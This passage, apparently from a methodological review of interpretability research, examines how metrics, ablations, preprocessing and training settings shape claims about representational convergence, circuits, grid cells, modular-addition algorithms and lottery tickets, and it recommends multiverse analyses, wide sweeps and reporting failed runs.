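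Their appendices describe how they chose these settings. They first tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' similarity scores across all pairs of inputs, and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to neighbor overlap, arguing that the exact similarity between a network's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They averaged the language model's activations over the whole caption because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They also capped the most extreme activation values, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and kept the best match.

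Huh and colleagues had a sensible reason for each choice and disclosed them all. But they made some of these choices after seeing that the alternative showed little of the trend, so the trend is partly a result of how they chose the settings.

### Chance similarity and the permutation correction

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked what scores two unrelated networks would get. For neighbor overlap the answer is simple. If the lists are unrelated, each is a random draw of k items from the n − 1 others, and the expected overlap is

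k / (n − 1) = 10 / 1,023 ≈ 0.0098

A score of 0.16 is about 16 times that.

CKA has a much higher chance level, which grows with the ratio of the activations' width d (their number of entries) to the number of inputs n. For two sets of pure noise with the same width, it is roughly d / (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for a width of 128, 0.5 for a width of 1,024 and 0.8 for a width of 4,096. This happens because random activations in a very wide space are nearly perpendicular to each other. In both networks, each input's activation is then similar only to itself, and this shared pattern raises the CKA score. Real activations vary along fewer directions than pure noise, so the problem is milder in practice. But more capable models are usually wider, so the chance level tends to rise with capability even if the networks have nothing in common.

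Keeping the best layer match adds a second inflation. With M layer pairs, the expected maximum of the chance scores is at most

μ + C·σ·√(log M)

where μ is the average chance score, σ measures how much chance scores vary, and C is a constant. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, while a 24-layer and a 32-layer model have 768. If the chance scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 144 would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 768 about 3.2. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller. For neighbor overlap it hardly matters. The standard deviation is only about 0.001 if the images vary independently, so even the best of 768 chance scores would be around 0.013.

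Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer. Recompute all the scores and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step, for example 200 times. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the 191st of these 201 values as the threshold τ.
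4. Set the corrected score to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the real score, or to zero if s is below τ.

A raw overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.013 becomes 0.149. Shuffling removes only the match between images and captions. The networks keep the same width and number of layers, and the shuffled data go through the same search as the real data.

After the correction, the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA score with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures the gap left after rotating one set of activations onto the other, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after the correction. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close together but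 not on how close they are. They called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and presented it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

The correction most weakened the results from metrics that Huh and colleagues had not relied on, and their main result remained after it. The correction still weakens their conclusion, because a shared model of reality should involve more than shared lists of neighbors. A correlation of 0.45 is also weaker evidence for a trend, but not evidence against one.

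### Fifteen million candidates

An item's nearest neighbors depend on which other items are in the dataset. Among 1,024 captioned images, the nearest match to a photograph of a sports car may be the only other car, so the image list and the caption list agree because there is no other close match. Among millions, the nearest image in the vision model might show a car in the same pose, while the nearest caption in the language model might describe the same make of car.

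Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by keeping the original 1,024 images as queries and enlarging the set they searched for neighbors. When they compared each image's 10 nearest neighbors, the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. For the single nearest neighbor, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. The overlap stayed stable when they instead set the number of neighbors to 1% of the candidates, which is about 10 images in the original set but 150,000 in the set of 15 million. Overlap among 150,000 neighbors can show whether two models agree on a broad category such as vehicles, but not whether they agree on which cars resemble each other.

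Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large set, so a set of that size does not make every pair of networks look dissimilar. The largest set came from a general web collection rather than Wikipedia, so the last increase in size also changed the kind of data. However, the advantage of stronger language models had already disappeared with a million Wikipedia images at k = 10, and it came back when k was 1% of the set.

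An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million candidates. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so overlap above chance does not establish convergence. This is a good reply to the claim that the networks share a single representation, but not to the weaker claim that they share some structure. The reply also affects Gröger and colleagues' conclusion, because the "local" neighborhoods that survived their correction were already coarse.

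The choice of metric also affects the size of the gap. Koepke and colleagues compared models on photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, with long captions. When they used CKA, agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models. With a metric that compares the ranking of all distances, it reached only 51–58%. CKA gives most weight to a few dominant directions, which the two kinds of model share, whereas the ranking also reflects finer differences. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but only up to about 100 to 250 words.

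Koepke and colleagues also asked whether newer language models still follow the original trend. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. On two tests closer to predicting ordinary text, the line still had some predictive power.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced part of this weakening to the captions. Across 21 language models, they measured the correlation between alignment with a vision model and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.26 on short computer-written captions, 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.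 *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that activations depend on the input data as well as the model, so capability alone is unlikely to explain alignment.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alignment can correlate with capability across old and new models even if the newest models fall below the trend for older models. Herbst and colleagues also used 10 neighbors among 1,024 images, so their result concerns coarse agreement. Their results give a better idea of what a score of 0.16 means. On informative captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with captions. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data scored around 0.5.

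### Which inputs are linked, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbor overlap with CKA. Neighbor overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA is global and also depends on how similar they are. If only one survives the correction, either difference could be responsible.

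You and colleagues therefore added a global metric that ignores distances. They linked all 1,024 inputs in a minimum spanning tree, the set of 1,023 links that connects everything with the smallest total length, and counted the links that the vision and language trees shared. To bring distances back in, they gave each shared link a weight

w = exp(−|log d_image − log d_text| / τ)

d_image and d_text are the rescaled lengths of the link in the two models, and τ sets how closely they must agree. This τ is unrelated to the threshold in the permutation correction. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and less than 0.0001 at τ = 0.01.

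Across 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with capability, even after the permutation correction. Requiring similar distances reduced the local and global scores almost in parallel, to less than 6% of their original values at τ = 0.01. You et al. acknowledge that the formula guarantees some decline. The trend with capability also weakened as they made the requirement stricter, which is better evidence than the decline itself. They concluded that networks converge on relations at both scales, and much less on distances.

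One of the paper's results casts doubt on the global part of this conclusion. Tree overlap and neighbor overlap ranked the 204 pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968), so the two metrics might be measuring nearly the same thing.

### When the correction reverses a trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed this suspicion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. These links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language trees shared, so tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as neighbor overlap with k = 1. The remaining shared links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this match improves with model size.

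They then examined the permutation correction. For four families of language models, they calculated the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA score over all layer pairs, and averaged the correlation over the vision models.

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Raw trend | Corrected trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
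| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On LLaMA-1, the correction turned a positive trend into a strongly negative one. This can happen when the threshold rises along with the raw score. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, while a large one has a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30. Their corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model now scores lower than the small one.

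Shi and colleagues explain the rising threshold with an exact formula for the chance level of CKA:

chance CKA = √(D_A · D_B) / (n − 1)

D_A and D_B are the effective dimensions of the two layers, which measure how many directions their activations really spread over. With effective dimensions of 20 and 80 and 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.04. Raising the second dimension to 320 doubles the chance level. When the researcher keeps the best of many layer pairs, the threshold is set by the pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. One layer with a large effective dimension can therefore raise the threshold for the whole model. Neighbor overlap avoids this because its chance level is k / (n − 1) at every layer of every model.

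The correction is still valid as a test of whether two networks are related at all. Gröger and colleagues proved that it limits false alarms to 5%, but that guarantee doesn't cover using the corrected scores to rank models of different sizes. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

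Their evidence has gaps too. They had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, and three models can be ranked in just six ways, so the exact p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Averaging over 17 vision models doesn't help much, because each is compared with the same three language models. Two of their predictions also failed. They predicted that the Pythia trend would drop by at least 0.10, but it dropped by only 0.04. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to stay positive if they corrected each layer pair before picking the best, but it fell to −0.88, and this failure bears directly on their explanation.

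Capping extreme activation values during preprocessing had an even larger effect. With the cap, which the original study used, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap, after subtracting the average shuffled score. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. This is only one model family at one depth, but it shows that even neighbor overlap, which had survived the permutation correction, can depend on a choice that Huh and colleagues explained in one sentence of an appendix.

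### What each side can still claim

| Study | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Better language models often agree more with vision models about coarse similarity | The networks are approaching one shared representation |
| Gröger and colleagues | Raw CKA scores of networks with different widths and depths are not comparable, and neighbor overlap is well above chance | Global convergence is absent |
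| Koepke and colleagues | Vision and language models agree much less on fine detail than two models of the same kind do | The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 measures how much structure they share |
| You and colleagues | The trend weakens when distances have to match | Global relations converge independently of nearest neighbors |
| Shi and colleagues | Scale, metric and correction explain much of the disagreement | Global convergence has been established |

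The two scores in the entry for Koepke and colleagues describe different levels of detail, because enlarging the set at a fixed k moves the comparison to shorter distances. Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on another collection of images. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 for vision and language models. It fell more slowly for pairs of vision models, and hardly at all for copies of one language model trained from different seeds. The differences between these rates are better evidence than any single score, because the change of scale was the same for all the pairs.

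The original hypothesis therefore has good support only in a much weaker form than its name suggests. Most of the remaining disagreement is about which weaker form is right.

### One circuit, several ablations

Circuit scores depend on settings in a similar way. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in sentences about Mary and John. The difference between the two names' logits was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for their circuit alone, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

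When the researchers ablated the rest of the model, they used averages over similar sentences, but they could have used zeros or the output from one other sentence. They also removed whole parts of the model, while other researchers remove individual connections between parts. Removing connections is stricter, because two heads in the circuit can then exchange information only by the routes that the researcher has specified.

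In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders varied such choices for several circuits, including this one, and found that the scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. They attribute this to the ablation helping to define the task. An average over similar sentences still carries the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zeros remove that information, so the circuit has to supply it as well. The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the ablation, and comparing it with another circuit's score under a different ablation is not very informative.

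Later work has tried to make the choice less arbitrary. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, 2024) replaces a part's output with the constant that damages the model's performance least, so the remaining damage is more likely to come from the missing information than from an unusual value. *MIB* (Aaron Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses one kind of ablation for every method and combines the scores of circuits of many sizes, so the result doesn't depend on a single cutoff for which parts to include. This makes the methods comparable, but the shared ablation can still be wrong for a particular claim.

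A stable score wouldn't guarantee a stable circuit either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Maxime Méloux, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard reran a leading automatic circuit-finding method with resampled inputs, paraphrased prompts and different settings. The circuits varied considerably.

### Reading a robustness table

Authors often answer worries about settings with a robustness table, which shows the same result under several settings. The first thing to check is whether a change of setting also changes the question. Going from 10 neighbors to 1% of a large set shifts the measurement from fine detail to broad categories, so a different score is a finding about the networks. Capping extreme activations, by contrast, doesn't correspond to anything in the Platonic hypothesis. If capping reverses the trend, defenders of the hypothesis need to explain why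 the capped version is the right one.

The number of rows in a table can also mislead. The corrected trends for LLaMA-1 could fill 17 rows, one for each vision model, but they all depend on the same three language models. Similarly, rows for neighbor overlap and tree overlap look like two confirmations, although most of the shared tree links are nearest-neighbor links. A reader should also ask what stayed the same in every row. Gröger and colleagues tried many metrics, but their main comparison of images and text used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs throughout, so it couldn't show the effect of a larger set or better captions.

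Most tables change one setting at a time, which can hide a problem that arises only when two settings combine. On LLaMA-1, searching all layers without the correction gave a positive trend, and applying the correction at a fixed layer did not change the trend's sign. The sign reversed only when the search over all layers was combined with the correction. A table that started from a fixed layer without the correction and changed each setting separately would not have shown the reversal.

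### Multiverse analysis

A multiverse analysis shows how much a result depends on measurement settings by running every reasonable combination of settings and reporting all the results. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx and colleagues proposed it for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). A 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues illustrates the need for it. In that study, 29 teams analyzed the same data to find out whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

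For the Platonic hypothesis, a modest multiverse might include three metrics, three ways of choosing layers, activations with and without the cap, three sets of captions, and scores with and without the permutation correction. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 108 analyses. If the trend is positive in nearly all of them, no single choice can be responsible for it. If it is positive in about half, the researcher can look for the setting that separates the positive results from the rest, which often shows what the claim depends on. Shi and colleagues did part of this when they varied the metric, the layers, the preprocessing and the correction.

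The share of positive results is not the probability that the hypothesis is true, because many of the 108 analyses are near copies of each other, and a researcher can raise or lower the share by adding more variants of one metric. Deciding which settings are reasonable also takes judgment, and including bad ones can hide a real effect. Analyses that answer different questions, such as coarse and fine agreement, should be reported separately. To estimate how many positive trends would appear by chance, the researcher can shuffle the captions and rerun the whole multiverse. This extends the permutation correction from the choice of layers to all the other choices.

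Computing time is rarely a good reason not to test similarity scores under several measurement settings. Running the models takes the most computation, and the researcher can reuse the stored activations for every metric and correction. Gröger and colleagues report that 200 shuffles take 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for neighbor overlap on a single older graphics card. A multiverse of measurement settings is still limited, because every analysis in it uses the same trained networks.

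## Sensitivity to training settings

A structure that shows up under every metric may still be peculiar to the networks the researcher studied. Retraining with a different architecture, loss, learning rate or random seed can produce a network that does the task just as well without that structure. If nearly every network that learns the task develops the structure, the task itself probably favors it. The task alone can't explain a structure that appears only with one loss and a few learning rates.

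Sensitivity to training settings matters most for theories about what networks must develop. A single network that learns the task without the predicted structure refutes such a theory. A theory about what networks usually develop can survive some exceptions, but testing it requires counting them. Saxe and colleagues changed one such setting when they replaced tanh with ReLU, and neuroscientists have since argued over a much larger change.

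### Grid cells in rats and in networks

A grid cell is a neuron that fires at many places in a room, and these places form a regular triangular lattice. Neuroscientists discovered grid cells in rats in 2005. The cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts. Nearby place cells fire in only one or a few spots. Much evidence links grid cells to path integration, the process by which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

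In 2018 two groups trained networks on path integration and looked for grid cells inside them. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found grid-like units, though the lattices were often square. Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Ben Sorscher and colleagues later wrote that hexagonal grids "arise generically" in biologically plausible networks trained on this task. If networks develop grid cells without being trained to, path integration could be why brains have them.

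### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to track their position in a simulated arena 2.2 meters square. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimizer, loss, seed and several other settings, including the format in which the network reported its position. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had grid-like units. The criterion was generous, since a network qualified if just one unit had a high enough lattice score.

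The 10% share of networks with grid cells depends on the settings in the sweep. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have raised the share. The networks with grid cells differed from the rest mainly in their output format, and this difference is more informative than the percentage.

Networks that reported plain coordinates, or a distance and an angle, did not develop grid cells. Neither did networks whose outputs imitated place cells with a simple bump of activity (a Gaussian) around each cell's preferred location. Grid cells appeared when each bump also had a ring of negative values around it. A simplified calculation in one dimension shows why the ring matters. Suppose that the bump has width 1 and the ring has width 2. The strength of a repeating pattern with frequency k in the target is then

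strength(k) = A·exp(−k²/2) − B·exp(−2k²)

where A and B set the sizes of the bump and the ring. Without a ring, B is zero and the strength is greatest at k = 0, which means no repeating pattern at all. With A = B = 1, the strength is zero at k = 0 and peaks near k = 0.96, a pattern that repeats every 6.5 bump widths. The target therefore has a preferred spacing before training starts, and the network learns a lattice with that spacing.

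The relative heights of the bump and ring also matter. If they are equal, A is 1 and B is 2, and the component at k = 0 (−1) is again larger in magnitude than the peak (0.38). Schaeffer and colleagues found that several earlier papers described such an equal-height target, but that the code used a different formula. Of the two targets, only the one in the code produced grid cells.

Even targets of the right general shape worked unreliably. In a dense search of the region where theory allowed lattices, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the standard target, and two repeats of that run with different random seeds did poorly. When the researchers gave the artificial place cells several bumps of various sizes, as real ones have, the networks still tracked their position accurately but developed no grid cells.

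### The reply and the theory's conditions

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that the sweep agreed with their theory, since grid cells had appeared where the theory predicted them and nowhere else. The fullest version of their theory, published as *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), requires that units never have negative activity and that the outputs have a center and a surround (the bump and its ring).

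This defends the theory well but the headline claim poorly. The theory correctly predicts that networks with other outputs will lack grid cells, but the first highlight on the paper's front page credits path integration and nonnegative activity without mentioning the outputs. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that fine-tuning had never been their main complaint. They objected that researchers had chosen an unlikely output format that produces grid cells, and then presented the grid cells as a result of path integration.

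The two sides also disagreed about facts that more training runs could settle. Sorscher and colleagues reported that the result was robust to the width of the bump, but they had varied the width only from 11 to 13 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied it from 8 to 20 cm and found that small changes could eliminate the grid cells. They repeated their sweep with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, to match the networks in the reply, and got the same result.

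The reply also came with code in which simple bumps did produce lattices, though square ones. That code used a more elaborate network with 50% dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in one layer at each training step. With much less dropout, a lower learning rate or a different optimizer, the lattices disappeared, but the network still tracked its position well. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) had already found that the learning rate helped determine whether a similar network developed hexagonal or square lattices.

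So the theory's conditions seem close to necessary in the simpler networks, but they are not sufficient, and they may not hold in the brain. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) compared two of the theory's assumptions about place cells with recordings from real place cells and concluded that both are probably false.

### What path integration contributes

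Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the dispute in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They consider the fine-tuning objection interesting but not fatal, because the brain could use the right parameters. They see the ring as a bigger problem, since simple bumps fit real place cells better.

Their review also describes the role of path integration more precisely. A network that only has to encode position, with a suitable loss, can develop hexagonal lattices without tracking movement. But these lattices fall into two groups rotated by about 30 degrees from each other, which doesn't happen in real modules. Adding path integration aligns them. This makes sense because the cells in an aligned module are shifted copies of each other. A step north always moves activity from one cell to the same neighbor, wherever the animal is, so the network needs only one rule for each movement.

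Brains have several grid cell modules with different spacings, but most trained networks develop only one. Dorrell and Whittington attribute this to losses that keep rewarding a network for separating positions that are already distinguishable. Two sets of models trained without this continued reward developed several modules, including one set built by Schaeffer and colleagues, who criticized the original claim.

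The review concludes that networks robustly develop grid cells when they must integrate their path, encode position well and respect biological limits such as low, nonnegative activity, but that the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear. Other researchers found that in standard recurrent networks, units with striped activity patterns do the path integration, and the network can do it without its grid cells. This is a problem for explanations of grid cells based on their usefulness for path integration.

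A reviewer of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* raised a problem with inferring the function of grid cells from networks that develop them. Such a network is evidence about the cells' function if we already know the brain's constraints, or about the constraints if we already know the function. A researcher who adjusts the constraints until grid cells appear can't also treat the result as evidence of what the cells are for.

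### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is arithmetic on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does it. With angles measured from 12 o'clock and 30 degrees per hour, the calculation for 8 + 6 goes as follows:

1. The network places each number on a circle, as a cosine and a sine. The 8 is at 240°, or (−0.5, −0.87), and the 6 is at 180°, or (−1, 0).
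2. It combines the two points with the trigonometric identities for adding angles. The new cosine is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the new sine is (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. This is the point at 60°.
3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angle from that point. The 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the 8 scores −1.

The real network added numbers modulo 113, so the right answer's neighbors on such a circle would score 0.998. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles that order the numbers differently, and adds the scores. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle, so it gets the highest total.

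In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that only some transformers learn this algorithm when they learn modular addition. Its second step has to multiply numbers that come from the two inputs, which attention makes possible. When Zhong and colleagues made a network's attention constant, it learned another method. They named the new method Pizza and the original Clock.

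Pizza takes the average of the two points. For 8 and 6 this is (−0.75, −0.43), in the direction of 7 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on the line through 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock, so the network only has to determine which line the average is on. It can do that with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU. The two algorithms give each possible answer c the scores

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
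Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is 30° on an ordinary clock. The extra factor is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but zero for 1 + 7, because opposite numbers average to the center of the circle, which lies on every line. A Pizza network needs several circles to cover for these failures. With only one circle left, the network with constant attention got 33% of the sums right, and its errors depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the formula predicts. The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in this network's scores, compared with 75% for Clock.

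Both kinds of network reached 100% accuracy, so they could not have been told apart by their answers alone. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp boundary, with Pizza below it and Clock above. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. Many networks learned neither algorithm in a clean form. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles.

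Work from 2025 and 2026 has restored some of the lost generality at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. In its exact form, the theorem lets you work out a number's position on a 12-hour clock from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together single one out.

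This is a real unification, but the more abstract description omits a detail researchers may need, which is that one network has trouble with opposite numbers and the other doesn't. Whether two networks have "the same algorithm" thus depends on the level of description, so researchers making a universal claim should specify the level before anyone compares the networks.

Two papers extend the pattern to other networks and tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined multiplication, for which networks had seemed to use a messier algorithm. It seemed messier because of how researchers had chosen to analyze it, which is a measurement setting. The network turns multiplication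 into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

### Lottery tickets

The lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin published in 2019, proposes that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one, the winning ticket, that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy. To find it, a researcher trains the large network, removes the smallest weights, resets the others to their starting values and trains again. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 11% are left after ten rounds.

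*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that the procedure found no winning tickets in two standard image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-18. It did work when the learning rate started low and rose gradually, and it also worked better when the researchers reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) found that when small networks do best with a high learning rate, different starting weights give about the same accuracy.

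The usual claim today is therefore about weights from early in training. It covers more networks than the original claim did, but it no longer includes the idea that the ticket is already there in the random starting weights.

### Refutation or missing condition

If a theory says a result doesn't depend on training settings, evidence that it does refutes the theory. The claims that networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells and that transformers learn the Clock algorithm are both false as general statements. There may still be something general to discover in each case, because a theory can correctly identify a cause but be wrong about how often that cause is enough to produce the result.

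By Lakatos's standard, adding a condition to a theory refines it if the condition correctly predicts what happens in new networks, but only rescues it if the condition just excludes the settings that didn't work. The strength of attention predicts quite well whether a network will learn Clock or Pizza, since a researcher can look up a new network's attention and width on the map and predict its algorithm. The theory that networks learn one of several algorithms, depending on attention and width, is therefore better than the one it replaced.

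Sorscher and colleagues proposed the center-surround condition before the large sweep, so they did not invent it to explain the failures. It correctly predicted where grid cells would be absent but was less successful at predicting where they would appear. It also puts the lattice's spacing into the target, so finding that spacing in the network is not very surprising, and the condition may explain little even if it is true.

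A condition also has to hold in the systems that the theory is supposed to explain. A theory of trained networks can require center-surround outputs because a programmer can supply them, but a theory of the brain can require them only if place cells have them. Likewise, a safety researcher who finds a structure only in small models trained with an unusual loss has learned something about those models, but has no reason yet to expect the structure in a commercial model.

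### How wide a sweep should be

The rule is to vary every setting over which the claim generalizes.

| Claim | What to vary |
|---|---|
| This network has the structure | No training settings |
| This training recipe produces it | The random seed |
| Networks that learn this task develop it | Also architecture, size, activation function, loss, output format, optimizer, learning rate and regularization |
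| Networks in general develop it | Also the task and the kind of data |

The number of runs depends on how strong the claim is. If all of n independent runs show the structure, the true share could still, at 95% confidence, be as low as

0.05^(1/n)

If a structure appears in every one of a set of independent training runs, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on how often it appears is 37% for three runs, 72% for nine and 95% for 59. Finding the structure in all of three seeds, a common number to test, is therefore compatible with it being absent most of the time.

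The same formula works when each run uses a random combination of settings from stated ranges. Testing every combination of six settings with four values each, with three seeds, would take 12,288 runs. With random combinations, 59 runs without a failure support the claim that at least 95% of the combinations produce the structure, however many settings there are. But if the structure fails in only 1% of combinations, 59 runs will miss this more than half the time. So it also helps to start from a combination that works and change one setting at a time until the structure disappears or the network no longer learns the task. A range of 11 to 13 cm is much too narrow to reach either point.

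Retraining a large language model 59 times is impractical for an interpretability paper, but researchers can compare existing models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token. These heads formed after about 1,000 training steps at every size, but the layer in which they formed varied much more. The results support a general claim about when the heads form in Pythia models, but count against one about where they form. They are weak evidence about other model families, because all the models had the same training data and similar architectures. Trott also points out that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models, since companies and laboratories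 built them for their own purposes.

### Reporting the runs that failed

Networks that learn a task without the structure a theory predicts are counterexamples to that theory. Papers should count them separately from networks that never learned the task, which provide little evidence about how networks do it. In the grid cell sweep, the reported percentages imply that roughly 1,100 networks failed to learn the task, 8,900 learned it without grid cells and 1,000 learned it with them. If a paper showed only examples from the last group, readers would not know that most of the networks that learned the task had no grid cells.

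The count should include exploratory runs. If a researcher tries five output formats and sweeps only the one that produced the structure, a 95% success rate applies to that format and not to the task in general. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend that authors describe the conditions under which a structure does and doesn't appear, instead of presenting its appearance as the achievement. This means publishing each run's settings, task performance and structure score, along with the cutoff for success and the score noise would get. Authors should also publish the code, since readers of the grid cell papers could find out which target had produced the result only from the code.

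## When several explanations fit the same network

Retraining a network can change its structure, but even when the weights stay the same, two researchers can explain what the network does in different ways, and both explanations can pass the same tests.

### Accuracy, faithfulness and identifiability

A network's accuracy is how often it gives the right answer. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the network's behavior, mistakes included. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation does equally well. If 85 different circuits each reproduce every output of a network, all of them are perfectly faithful, and we can't tell from the outputs which one the network uses.

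Explanations that we can't tell apart with the available evidence form an equivalence class. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, then 3 and 7 are in the same class as 4 and 6. We can identify their average, which is 5 for every pair in the class, but not the numbers themselves. The class depends on which tests we can run. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but we can tell them apart with a magnet.

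### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They applied two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

One strategy looks for the location first and the algorithm second:

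1. List every subset of the neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.
2. Run each subset on its own and keep those that make no errors. In this network, 85 circuits passed.
3. Go through each circuit layer by layer and look for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that match each neuron's activations. This requires a cutoff above which an activation counts as 1.

The 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

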